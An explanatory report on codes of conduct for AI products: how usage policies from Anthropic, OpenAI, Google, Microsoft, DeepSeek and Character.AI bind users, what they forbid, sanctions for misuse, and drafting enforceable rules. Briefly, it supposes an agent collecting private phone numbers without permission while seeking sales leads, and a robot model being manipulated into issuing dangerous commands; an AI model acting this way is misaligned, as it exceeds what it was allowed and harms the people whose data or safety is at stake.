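# Codes of conduct for AI products and the consequences of malicious use

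## What codes of conduct for AI use are and whom they bind

A code of conduct for AI use is a written set of rules on what people may do with an artificial intelligence system. Most people encounter codes written by the companies that sell access to these systems, but industry bodies, professions and governments also write their own. Such rules are needed because the technology is so general. A language model that can draft a polite letter to a tenant can also draft a threatening one, and its maker cannot easily remove the ability to write threats without damaging its ability to write polite letters.

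The most common code of conduct for AI use is the usage policy, or acceptable use policy, in which a provider publishes rules on how people may and may not use its AI product. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and traced them back to the similar rules that operators of public-access computers, websites and social media had long published. A typical policy lists the content users must not generate and the fields in which they must not use the model. It also lets the company penalise users who break these rules, for instance by capping their queries or closing their accounts.

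A provider is a company that develops an AI model or offers access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product or work. A user is the person or organisation that gives the system its instructions. Companies define these roles differently in their own documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, calls everyone who submits inputs a "user", including deployers. Malicious use is use intended to harm others or break the law, as distinct from careless or mistaken use.

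### From the user to the model

Suppose someone asks the assistant in a budgeting app how to dispute a bank charge. The app adds instructions to the question, such as to discuss only money, and sends both to a model on OpenAI's servers. It does this through an API, an interface that lets one company's program use another's. Usually, the user has a contract with the company behind the app, and that company has one with OpenAI, but the user has no contract with OpenAI.

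The person has accepted the app firm's terms and may not know whose model is behind the assistant. The app firm has accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. The customer also promises not to let end users use the service to break the law or OpenAI's policies. If an end user breaks the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow to act. OpenAI may also limit or suspend the customer's own access, in which case the app's other users lose the service too.

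The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying the damages and legal fees, when a third party brings a claim over the customer's application or over use that violated the agreement. The agreement caps most other liabilities at twelve months' fees, but not this one.

Other providers use much the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require a customer "and its Users" to follow the usage policy. xAI, the maker of Grok, states in its business terms that a customer's right to offer the model to end users creates no direct contract between xAI and those users. As a matter of contract, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* generally reaches end users through the deployer, although the policy claims to cover the end users of any product that integrates Claude. The deployer has to copy the rules into its own terms or supervise its app closely enough to keep its promise that users will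 comply. Technical controls such as a filter on the model can stop a request regardless of who sent it.

The chain is shorter when a person uses the provider's own app. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the individual and the company. They include the usage policy and make the account holder responsible for all activity under the account.

### Why a usage policy binds

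A usage policy becomes binding when a contract makes compliance a condition of service. Users often enter that contract without signing anything. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, treat use of the service as agreement and require users to follow the usage policies. The terms let OpenAI suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules. OpenAI can also do so when the user has broken no written rule, if it determines that the law requires closure or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, its users or anyone else.

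The contract also sets out how disputes are handled. OpenAI lets users appeal a suspension and sends most disputes to private arbitration, but either side may go to court for an order to stop abuse of the service. The provider can also change the rules while the contract is in force. OpenAI's latest revision of its usage policies is dated 21 October 2026 and took effect on 20 November.

Because the terms are a contract, the provider can withdraw its service or sue, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone. A stranger whom the user defrauds is not a party to the contract and ordinarily has to seek a remedy elsewhere in the law. Customers with enough bargaining power can also negotiate the terms. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. Klyman saw a problem in such private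 arrangements because regulators and the public may think the published policy contains all the rules, while the company and its clients know it does not.

### Four kinds of rule

Usage policies sit alongside rules that bind by other means.

| Rule | Who writes it | What makes it binding | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company usage policy | The provider | A contract with the user or deployer | The provider, with a court or arbitrator behind it |
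| Model licence | The developer that releases the model | Acceptance of the licence as a condition of using the model | The developer, by ending the licence or suing |
| Industry standard or professional code | A standards body, industry group or profession | Voluntary adoption, a customer's contract, or membership of the profession | An auditor, who can refuse a certificate, or a professional body, which can discipline a member |
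| Law | Legislatures and regulators | The authority of the state, whether or not anyone agreed | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |

Licences matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their flagship models this way. The developer of such a model has no account to suspend, and must find the offender before it can enforce the licence. When Klyman wrote, nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the Responsible AI Licenses, a well-known family of such terms, and few people were paid to enforce them. He still expected the restrictions to do some good, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody polices it.

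A standard is a specification agreed by a recognised body, against which an outsider can check an organisation. Government-sponsored voluntary codes, including those of the G7 and Canada, are looser. Companies pledge to follow them, and Klyman noted that the codes do not recommend binding restrictions on risky uses. Professional codes are older than AI, and a doctor or lawyer owes the same duties with or without a chatbot. OpenAI tells users that its rules are "no substitute" for legal requirements or professional duties.

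Law applies to providers as well as to people who never accepted anyone's terms. According to Klyman, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's interim measures of July 2023 go further by requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, with steps including warnings, restricted functions and suspension.

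One act can breach several of these rules at once. A lawyer who uses a model to forge a client's bank statement violates the provider's policy, the profession's code and, in most places, the criminal law. The provider, the professional body and the prosecutor decide separately what to do, and none has to wait for the others.

### Rules for users and rules for the model

Besides rules for people and organisations, providers write rules for the model itself, which Klyman calls model behaviour policies. Developers implement these policies by training the model to be more likely to refuse certain requests, or by filtering its output.

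OpenAI's Model Spec is such a document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The update reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also sets a chain of command for conflicting instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In the budgeting app, the firm's instruction to discuss only money would prevail over a customer's request for a poem.

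In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Only the Spec itself can issue instructions at the highest, "root" level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implied wish can override guidelines. OpenAI had defended this arrangement in March in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

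The Model Spec places no requirements on users, so a user cannot breach it. When a model departs from it, the fault lies in the model or its training. Such faults are to be expected, since OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

The two sets of rules also differ in what they cover. Klyman observes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. A model can therefore refuse a request that the usage policy allows, or fully answer one that the policy forbids. Anthropic tells its users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

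### What can follow from a breach

The possible consequences, from the mildest to the most severe, are these:

1. Blocked answer: the model declines, or a classifier (an automated system that sorts out likely violations) stops the output.
2. Ended conversation: the system closes the exchange, and the user has to start a new one.
3. Warning: the provider tells the user that the account appears to have broken a rule.
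4. Limit: the provider slows the account down or switches off some of its functions.
5. Suspension: the provider stops the account for a period or until it has finished a review.
6. Ban: the provider ends the user's access for good.
7. Referral: the provider reports the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative.
8. Lawsuit: the provider, or someone the user harmed, asks a court for money or an order.
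9. Prosecution: the state charges the user with a crime, which can end in a fine or prison.

Warnings, limits, suspensions and bans are sanctions, penalties the provider can impose itself. A case need not go through the list in order. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, whether or not it has already warned the user. A prosecutor can also charge a fraudster whose provider never noticed the fraud.

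How far down the list a case goes depends heavily on intent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a plainly malicious case. The company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. Investigators found that the operation included a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, and efforts to hide where the operators came from. The deception was deliberate, though the audience seems to have been small.

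A manager might have a model rank three hundred job applications, then email rejections to the bottom two hundred applicants without reading their applications. Even though the manager means no harm, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and requires that applicants be told about the AI's role in the decision. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. For personal ChatGPT accounts, its consumer terms forbid using output about a person to make employment decisions at all, even after careful review.

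Both cases breach a usage policy, and a provider may suspend either account. Telling them apart is harder when the text of a request gives no clue. A dual-use request, such as one to find a flaw in a piece of software, serves legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. The program's owner and a thief might type it in identical words. Anthropic permits such work if the system's owner has authorised it, but a provider cannot confirm this from the conversation alone. A provider that guesses wrongly either helps the thief or flags an innocent user as a violator, which is called a false positive.

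## What existing codes for AI products forbid and require

Company codes for AI products prohibit some uses, however careful the user is, and allow others only if the user takes a precaution, such as having a doctor check a model's medical advice. Anthropic's Usage Policy of 12 November 2026 sets out both kinds of rule in detail.

### What Anthropic forbids everyone to do

Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards list prohibited conduct under fifteen headings. Many cover conduct that is a crime in most countries, including human trafficking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Others prohibit lawful conduct, such as generating pornography, promoting eating disorders and presenting AI-assisted work without proper attribution. Users also may not subject the company's models to sustained and needless cruelty, a rule reported in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel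 behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026).

The weapons rule covers the design, production and testing of weapons of every kind, as well as software for targeting and fire control, with no exception for licensed manufacturers. The rule on computer attacks has exceptions for work that the system's owner has authorised and for bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation invites outsiders to find and report flaws.

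Anthropic forbids surveillance that tracks people's location, communications or associations without their consent, and names facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. A bank may screen an account for fraud if the customer has agreed. Users may not have Claude make or suggest a decision to arrest, charge or sentence someone, even if a human reviews it. Courts and police may use Claude for legal research.

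The newest section of Anthropic's usage policy covers deceptive campaigns, both commercial and political. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections. The new section also covers a newer tactic, planting material in the places search engines and AI systems draw on for answers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) highlighted this tactic for marketers. A mattress company that had Claude write ten supposedly independent review sites would break this rule even if every statement about the mattress were true.

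### High-risk advice, decisions and machines

Anthropic allows some consequential uses on condition that people supervise them. It lists eleven areas in which a model's recommendation is "high-risk":

- legal advice
- medical advice
- personal finance and tax
- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to healthcare
- public benefits
- civil, administrative and immigration cases

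In each area, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or delivers it to someone who might rely on it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one for that work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The disclosure does not have to name the model.

Suppose a clinic builds an app on Claude that reads a patient's blood test and proposes a new dose of a drug. A suitably qualified clinician must review the proposal before the patient receives it, and the clinic must disclose the use of AI. Neither requirement applies when the app explains how the drug works or helps the patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given, because the model then gives no new advice about the patient's own case.

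Some decisions that wholly favour the individual are also exempt. Where the law permits, an insurer may let the model approve and pay a claim in full without human review. If the model recommends paying only part of the claim, a qualified person must review it first.

The 2026 version added controls for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval and could hurt someone. They cover vehicles and robots moving among people, heavy machinery, hazardous energy or chemicals, devices that act on the body, safety systems and industrial plant. For example, a qualified person must be able to watch a warehouse robot and stop it at any time. The robot must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The robot or a separate controller must enforce limits such as maximum speed independently of the model, so that they hold even if the model issues a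 dangerous command by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. The requirements exclude household devices whose worst failure is discomfort or inconvenience, so they do not normally apply to a robot vacuum cleaner.

A shorter set of rules applies whether or not a use is high-risk. Businesses must tell outside users that a chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Products for minors must follow separate guidelines as well as the law. People who build or deploy agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers) are responsible for what those agents do. For example, if an agent collects private phone numbers without permission while looking for sales leads, its deployer is responsible even if nobody told the agent to collect them.

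### Codes from five other companies

OpenAI's usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, are much shorter than Anthropic's. Many of the prohibitions are short phrases, such as "real money gambling" and "academic dishonesty", with no definition or examples. Some are broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and lobbying in general, and requires its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It also requires human review of high-stakes actions in twelve areas, most of which Anthropic covers too, but the policies contain no matching general duty to tell the affected person about the AI.

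Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, has four groups of rules, covering illegal or dangerous activity, security, sexual or violent content, and deception. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the December rewrite simplified the language and introduced no new policies. Several of the deception rules apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A museum that wants to recreate an extremist poster for an exhibition can therefore cite a written ground for an exception, but Google decides whether to grant it.

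Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, 1 April 2025) is mainly for businesses that build on Microsoft's services. Customers must watch for fraudulent sign-ups, control what goes into and comes out of their applications, test them continuously and give users a way to report abuse. A customer that builds an autonomous system must let people monitor it and step in, especially before irreversible actions. The code also forbids some things that other general codes do not. Customers may not build erotic or romantic chatbots, let end users create their own chatbots without oversight, or provide facial recognition to state or local police in the United States.

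Microsoft's code can apply to a business even when it uses another company's model. According to its *Summary of Changes* (2026), Microsoft added a statement in June that the code also applies to non-Microsoft models on Azure, its cloud service. The business may then also have to follow the model developer's rules.

The Chinese provider DeepSeek (2026) puts its rules in its Terms of Use, which it last updated on 27 March. Its broad content rules forbid users to generate anything that "may" embarrass or upset another person, which, read literally, would include a harsh restaurant review. People who publish the model's output must check its accuracy and label it as AI-generated. But DeepSeek expressly allows distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which Anthropic forbids unless it has given permission.

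Character.AI runs a companion app on which people talk to invented characters. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, captured the app's Community Guidelines on 11 May 2026 and found the same text in October. The guidelines deal largely with what people write and share in the app. They forbid users to promote or glorify self-harm, eating disorders or suicide, and the rule also covers extreme fitness content and body shaming. In October 2025 the company announced a ban on conversations between its characters and people under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). DeepSeek lets minors use its service with a guardian's consent.

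### The six codes compared

The table compares the rules on six kinds of use. "Not named" means the company has no specific rule on that use, although a general rule may cover it. Three of the Character.AI entries draw on Klyman's 2024 survey as well as the current guidelines.

| Matter | Anthropic (Nov. 2026) | OpenAI (Nov. 2026) | Google (Dec. 2024) | Microsoft (Apr. 2025) | DeepSeek (Mar. 2026) | Character.AI (May 2026) |
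|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Forbidden; authorised testing allowed | Malicious or abusive cyber activity forbidden | Phishing, malware and disruption forbidden | Unlawful attacks and malware campaigns forbidden | Intrusion, malware and unpermitted scanning forbidden | General rule against content that creates security risks |
| Weapons | All design, production and testing forbidden | Development, procurement and use forbidden | Not named; rules on violence and illegal goods | Not named; rules on violence and harm | Not named; rules on violence and crime | Rule on real-world violence; weapons not named in 2024 |
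| Sexual images of real people | Forbidden without consent, as are tools to make them; all explicit content forbidden | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden without consent; pornography forbidden | Forbidden without consent, even if not explicit; all explicit content forbidden | Not named; all explicit content forbidden | Rules on sexual content, nudity and sexual extortion |
| Election deception | Forbidden; honest campaigning allowed | Forbidden, along with all campaigning | Misleading claims about democratic processes forbidden | Forbidden; no simulated politicians, even with consent | Not named; rules on false information and impersonation | Rule on impersonation; political content banned in 2024 |
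| Surveillance | Tracking without consent forbidden, including in police investigations | Unauthorised monitoring and profiling forbidden; police use needs approval | Tracking without consent forbidden | Unlawful or persistent tracking forbidden | Not named; rule against infringing others' rights | Users must keep others' personal information private |
| Medical or legal advice | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure | Tools giving tailored licensed advice need a professional's involvement | False claims of expertise forbidden | Not named; oversight of consequential decisions | Users told not to treat output as professional advice | Legal advice restricted in 2024 |

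The codes agree most closely on computer attacks. All five general-purpose providers forbid them, although Anthropic and DeepSeek state most clearly that the ban depends on whether the system's owner has given permission. Four of the five also explicitly forbid intimate images made without consent. DeepSeek relies on its ban on sexually explicit content, which would not cover an image that is humiliating but not explicit. This gap may matter less because DeepSeek describes its outputs as text, tables and code.

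The most striking omission is a rule on weapons, which Google and Microsoft both lack. The gap matters more for lawful work than for attacks, because a user who asked Gemini, Google's model, for bomb-making instructions for an attack would plainly break Google's rules on violence and illegal activity. A licensed company that used an AI product to design a rifle sight would breach Anthropic's policy and, on an ordinary reading, OpenAI's, but Google's policy does not expressly forbid it. Microsoft could rely on its ban on using its services in any way that can harm people.

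The codes also differ on honest political work. A volunteer may use Claude for help with an accurate leaflet for a council candidate. OpenAI's policy, on its face, forbids the same leaflet as campaigning. Google objects only if it misleads people. Microsoft would allow honest text but not a synthetic recording of the candidate's voice, even if the candidate asked for one.

OpenAI's rule on medical advice applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others. A start-up that sells a rash-diagnosis app without a doctor's involvement breaks the rule, but someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash does not. DeepSeek does not forbid such an app, but it warns users against relying on the answers and requires human review before anyone uses an output to make an important medical decision about a person.

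### Klyman's inventory of 2024

Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers found still wider variation. He read line by line each developer's terms of service, licence or separate policy restricting how people could use its models, and listed every distinct use that it prohibited. He then recorded which of the 127 restrictions appeared in each developer's document, counting a restriction as present only where the wording was nearly identical.

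Klyman found that the most common restrictions were on misinformation and harassment, which each appeared in 26 policies. Restrictions on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only nine policies restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice, and seven restricted weapons, as did seven for surveillance. Anthropic had the most restrictions, with 69, followed by OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

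A policy with more restrictions is not necessarily stricter. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, so a policy that never mentioned fraud still covered it. Klyman made this point and suggested another reason to distrust the totals. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 restrictions, while the others averaged 20, perhaps partly because a developer that cannot enforce its rules against individuals loses little by adding more.

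Klyman measured agreement between policies by calculating the share of the 127 restrictions that each pair of developers either both had or both lacked. This makes short policies look alike. Two policies with ten restrictions each and none in common would still match on the other 107, for a score of 0.84. Long policies can also look more different than they are, because the same ban in different words may count as two restrictions. The scores are therefore a rough guide to fragmentation, but the underlying counts leave little doubt that the policies were fragmented. More than two-thirds of the developers had no rule on politics, and the same was true of medical advice.

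Klyman expected this variation to cause practical problems. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of the other six. To enforce every developer's rules, Amazon would have had to build filters for several substantially different codes. People who used several models in a day could break a rule by accident. Developers also had little reason to train models to refuse uses that few policies prohibited.

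Some restrictions protected the developers' businesses. Six developers expressly banned using their models' outputs to train other models. Another 16 banned using their models to build a competing service, which in Klyman's view covered such training too. He argued that these bans reduce the supply of training data and concentrate the market. Rules on weapons, surveillance and politics can also prevent whole industries from using the models.

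OpenAI now defends its own training ban on safety grounds, because training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but it does not fully explain the rule, which bans training models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's, however good their safeguards are, but does not cover poorly protected models that don't compete with OpenAI. The October 2026 revision spelled out the restriction in more detail, and it now covers grading answers and choosing training data as well as generating the data.

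### What has changed since the survey

Anthropic has reversed much of its position on politics. In 2024 it prohibited all campaign and lobbying content. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that this had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 it prohibited only deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. The 2026 version spelled out several forms of deception but, as Rijo noted, dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Shanklin described the new election policy as a tightening ahead of the American midterms, but it took effect nine days after the vote. OpenAI, which also restricted political content in 2024, still forbids campaigning.

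DeepSeek has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on competition. It was among the 16 developers that Klyman listed as banning competing services in 2024, but it now permits people to train other models on its outputs, subject to the law and its other terms. Klyman also found that DeepSeek and Baidu, another Chinese developer, forbade content "subverting state power" or "overthrowing the socialist system", in language taken from Chinese safety requirements. The restrictions in DeepSeek's English terms of March 2026 don't include this language, although users must still obey applicable laws and "regulatory policies".

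OpenAI's written policy once banned military use, but the company now approves it case by case. In January 2024 it reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, a change Klyman linked to its wish to work with armed forces. The current policy lets approved partners use its models for national security under conditions that include human judgement over the use of force.

Rules for robots have become more precise. Klyman criticised Meta's 2023 terms for Llama 2 because they restricted the model's use in operating "heavy machinery" without defining the phrase. A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have broken the terms, even in harmless research. Anthropic's 2026 controls address the same danger, but they depend on what the machine could do to a person and whether someone can stop it. A laboratory robot that handles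 harmless materials inside an enclosed instrument needs no special controls.

Anthropic also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, according to Rijo, so a newsroom no longer has to meet the requirements for those uses merely because it publishes AI-assisted articles. The rules against disinformation still apply to newsrooms.

### Who answers for the output

Providers' terms restrict uses and also settle who is responsible when an output causes harm. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues studied this in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Cambridge University Press, 2025). Between January and March 2023, they read the terms and privacy policies of 13 services. Six generated text, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Baidu's ERNIE. Four generated images, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and three generated audio or video.

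The study focused on copyright, data protection and disputes. Every provider made users liable if their output infringed someone's copyright, and all but possibly one gave users ownership of what they generated. Some providers, including OpenAI, also required users to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their use of the service. Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed and cost it money, "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you". No provider acknowledged that the way it had trained its model might lead to an infringement.

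Edwards and colleagues called this pattern the "platformisation paradigm". The providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as social media companies had done. Many copied the platforms' procedures for removing infringing material on request. The researchers objected that a generative model produces content itself in response to a prompt, unlike a social network, which stores what its users write. They concluded that providers were claiming platforms' protection from liability while escaping the duties that European law attaches to it, such as explaining moderation decisions and respecting users' fundamental rights.

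The study was a pilot with a small sample, and the researchers described its results as qualitative. It captured the terms only a few months after ChatGPT's release and did not include contracts between businesses. Even so, DeepSeek's 2026 terms follow much the same pattern. The company assigns its rights in the outputs to users and makes users responsible for them. Users must compensate DeepSeek for losses caused by their breaches, while DeepSeek generally limits its liability to the greater of twelve months' fees or $100. However, if DeepSeek is also at fault, the two sides share liability according to their degree of fault.

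One argument for putting some responsibility on users is that a provider cannot know, for example, whether someone will present an invented quotation as real. The argument is weaker when users could not have foreseen the harm, as when a model reproduces a protected passage that nobody asked for. Klyman also raised a difficulty with rules on self-harm. It may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for deliberately spreading self-harm material, but it is much less reasonable to hold a vulnerable person responsible for turning to the model for help.

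Edwards and colleagues proposed extending the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to providers of AI models. They also suggested that a requirement like China's might help remove abusive clauses in advance. Developers there must submit their terms to the internet regulator before launching a public service. In many countries, courts can already refuse to enforce unfair terms in consumer contracts, but a user needs the time and money to bring a case.

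## Drafting a rule that can be enforced

A provider has to decide whether someone broke a rule before it can penalise them for misuse, and vague wording makes this difficult. Suppose a policy says only that "harmful hacking" is banned, and a user asks for help finding a flaw in a login page. The policy does not specify whether looking for a flaw counts as hacking, whether harm must already have happened, or whether the site owner's permission would make the test acceptable. Two employees reviewing the conversation could reasonably reach opposite decisions about whether the user broke the policy.

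### The parts of a prohibition

A drafter can prevent most such disagreements by settling six points. The table applies them to Anthropic's ban on discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone misuse a computer system.

| Part | What the drafter must settle | Anthropic's vulnerability clause |
|---|---|---|
| People bound | Whose conduct the rule covers | Anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including through another company's app |
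| Act | What the person has to do | Discover or exploit a vulnerability; either is enough |
| Target | What the act is aimed at | Systems, networks or applications |
| Knowledge or intent | What the person must know or want | Nothing stated |
| Authorisation | Whose permission makes the act acceptable | The system owner's |
| Exceptions | What else stays allowed | Lawful research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or operates, or within the scope of a bug bounty programme or vulnerability disclosure policy |

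A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's published terms on how outsiders may look for flaws and report them.

The clause applies regardless of intent, so someone who mistypes an address and probes a stranger's server breaks it just as a thief does. Other parts of Anthropic's policy do depend on intent. It forbids unmasking anonymous people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", and bypassing its safeguards only when the user does so "intentionally". Because the vulnerability clause leaves intent out, a reviewer can decide on the target and the permission alone, without guessing at motives. The drawback is that honest mistakes count as breaches, so the provider has to consider intent later, when it chooses between a warning and a ban.

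A drafter could instead limit the rule to people who know, or should know, that the owner has not agreed. This would spare a tester whose client falsely claimed to own a server, but not one who never asked. Reviewers would have to judge what a careful person would have checked.

Exceptions need the same care as the ban. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it acknowledged that the exceptions in its earlier law enforcement rules had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses the company permitted.

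### One clause applied to four people

Suppose four people ask Claude to look for a flaw in a web application's login page. The first is a contracted tester, and the second is a student running a copy of the application on a personal laptop. The third is a bug hunter whose target is outside the scope of the company's bounty programme. The fourth plans to steal customer records and demand money for them.

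| Person | Does the clause allow it? | What Anthropic may be able to see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | Yes, if the contract covers that server | The target's address and any contract the tester pastes in | Whether the contract is genuine and current, and whether the client controls the server |
| Student | Yes, if the testing is lawful | Commands, file names and a local network address | Who owns the laptop, and what the student will do with the flaw |
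| Bug hunter | No, unless the owner has separately agreed | The target's name and the programme's public list of permitted targets | Any private permission, and whether the hunter misread the list |
| Extortionist | No | The technical requests, and the ransom demand if Claude helps to write it | Anything the extortionist does with other tools |

A local address suggests that the student is testing their own machine but does not prove it, because software can forward traffic from a local address to someone else's server. The student could also be using a university's laptop, and would then need permission unless they "operate" the machine, a term the policy does not define.

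The bug hunter's case may be the easiest to check, even though the hunter means no harm. If the company's programme covers its online shop and the hunter moves on to its payroll system, a reviewer can compare the target with the published list of permitted systems. The reviewer should still ask the hunter about private permission before imposing a penalty.

The extortionist's first requests may match the tester's word for word. If the extortionist then asks for help with a ransom demand, the reviewer can apply the policy's separate ban on extortion and no longer needs the vulnerability clause. But if the extortionist writes the demand without Claude, Anthropic's record will look much like the tester's.

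A well-drafted rule can make permission the deciding fact, but the provider cannot tell from the rule whether a user has it. A provider could require testers to keep proof of permission and produce it on request, which Anthropic's clause does not do. It can also act on weaker evidence. Anthropic's September 2023 policy allowed sanctions "if we discover" a violation, whereas the current one allows them "if we suspect that you may have violated" the rules. The lower threshold makes it easier to sanction an extortionist who leaves no proof, but it also puts the tester's account at greater risk.

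### Broad standards and specific lists

A broad word such as "harmful" covers conduct that nobody foresaw, while a specific list gives users fair notice because they can check it before they act. But lists leave gaps. A rule against phishing emails, for example, would not cover a phone call that uses a cloned voice. Anthropic combines the two by putting a broad heading over each group of prohibitions, followed by "This includes" and a list of examples. Reviewers can then compare a user's conduct with concrete cases, but users cannot assume that conduct missing from the list is allowed.

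Gaps in a rule matter less when the drafter can fill them quickly. As TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains, a provider can change its policies alone, but both sides must agree to change a contract. Anthropic revises its policy every year, and in 2026 it added examples drawn from misuse it had seen in the previous twelve months. It published the new text on 8 October, five weeks before the changes took effect. This process is fast for the company, but it gave customers whose products depended on the old wording only five weeks to adapt.

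Governments have faced the same choice in regulating false information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) compiles 409 laws, policies and proposals from 1995 to 2025. Earlier measures relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while newer ones more often target particular harms, such as deepfakes, election interference and intimate images shared without consent. Courts in India and Mongolia struck down measures that let authorities decide what was true.

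The dataset includes 34 measures that governments repealed or withdrew, or that courts struck down. This total does not show how many failed because of vague wording, and laws against false information are still among the most common. But legislators have increasingly targeted specific harms, and a company drafting a rule on disinformation has the same reasons to do so.

### The ban on cruelty to models

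Anthropic's October 2026 revision also added a rule much vaguer than the vulnerability clause. Users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The term "our models" is clear, but "sustained", "needless", "abusive" and "cruel" are matters of degree, and the policy doesn't define them.

According to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), Anthropic's announcement limited the rule to extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". It excluded common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Someone who swears at Claude for breaking their code does not violate the rule, and neither does a novelist who writes a scene in which an AI suffers. Someone who tells Claude every evening that it is worthless, for no further reason, probably violates it. A streamer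 who torments Claude to amuse an audience is harder to classify, because entertainment is a purpose but may not make the cruelty necessary.

These exclusions appear in the announcement but not in the clause. A user who reads only the policy cannot tell that research is exempt.

Claude will usually be the first to apply the rule. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and this will remain "the primary enforcement mechanism", according to AFP's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). The feature works on Claude.ai and Claude Code, so it is unclear from the announcement how Anthropic would enforce the ban in other companies' apps.

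*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) observed that the new wording does not explicitly mention banning users. The clause does not need to, because the policy's general terms let Anthropic suspend or close an account over any suspected violation. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reported that the company had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts and had set no precise threshold for prohibited cruelty.

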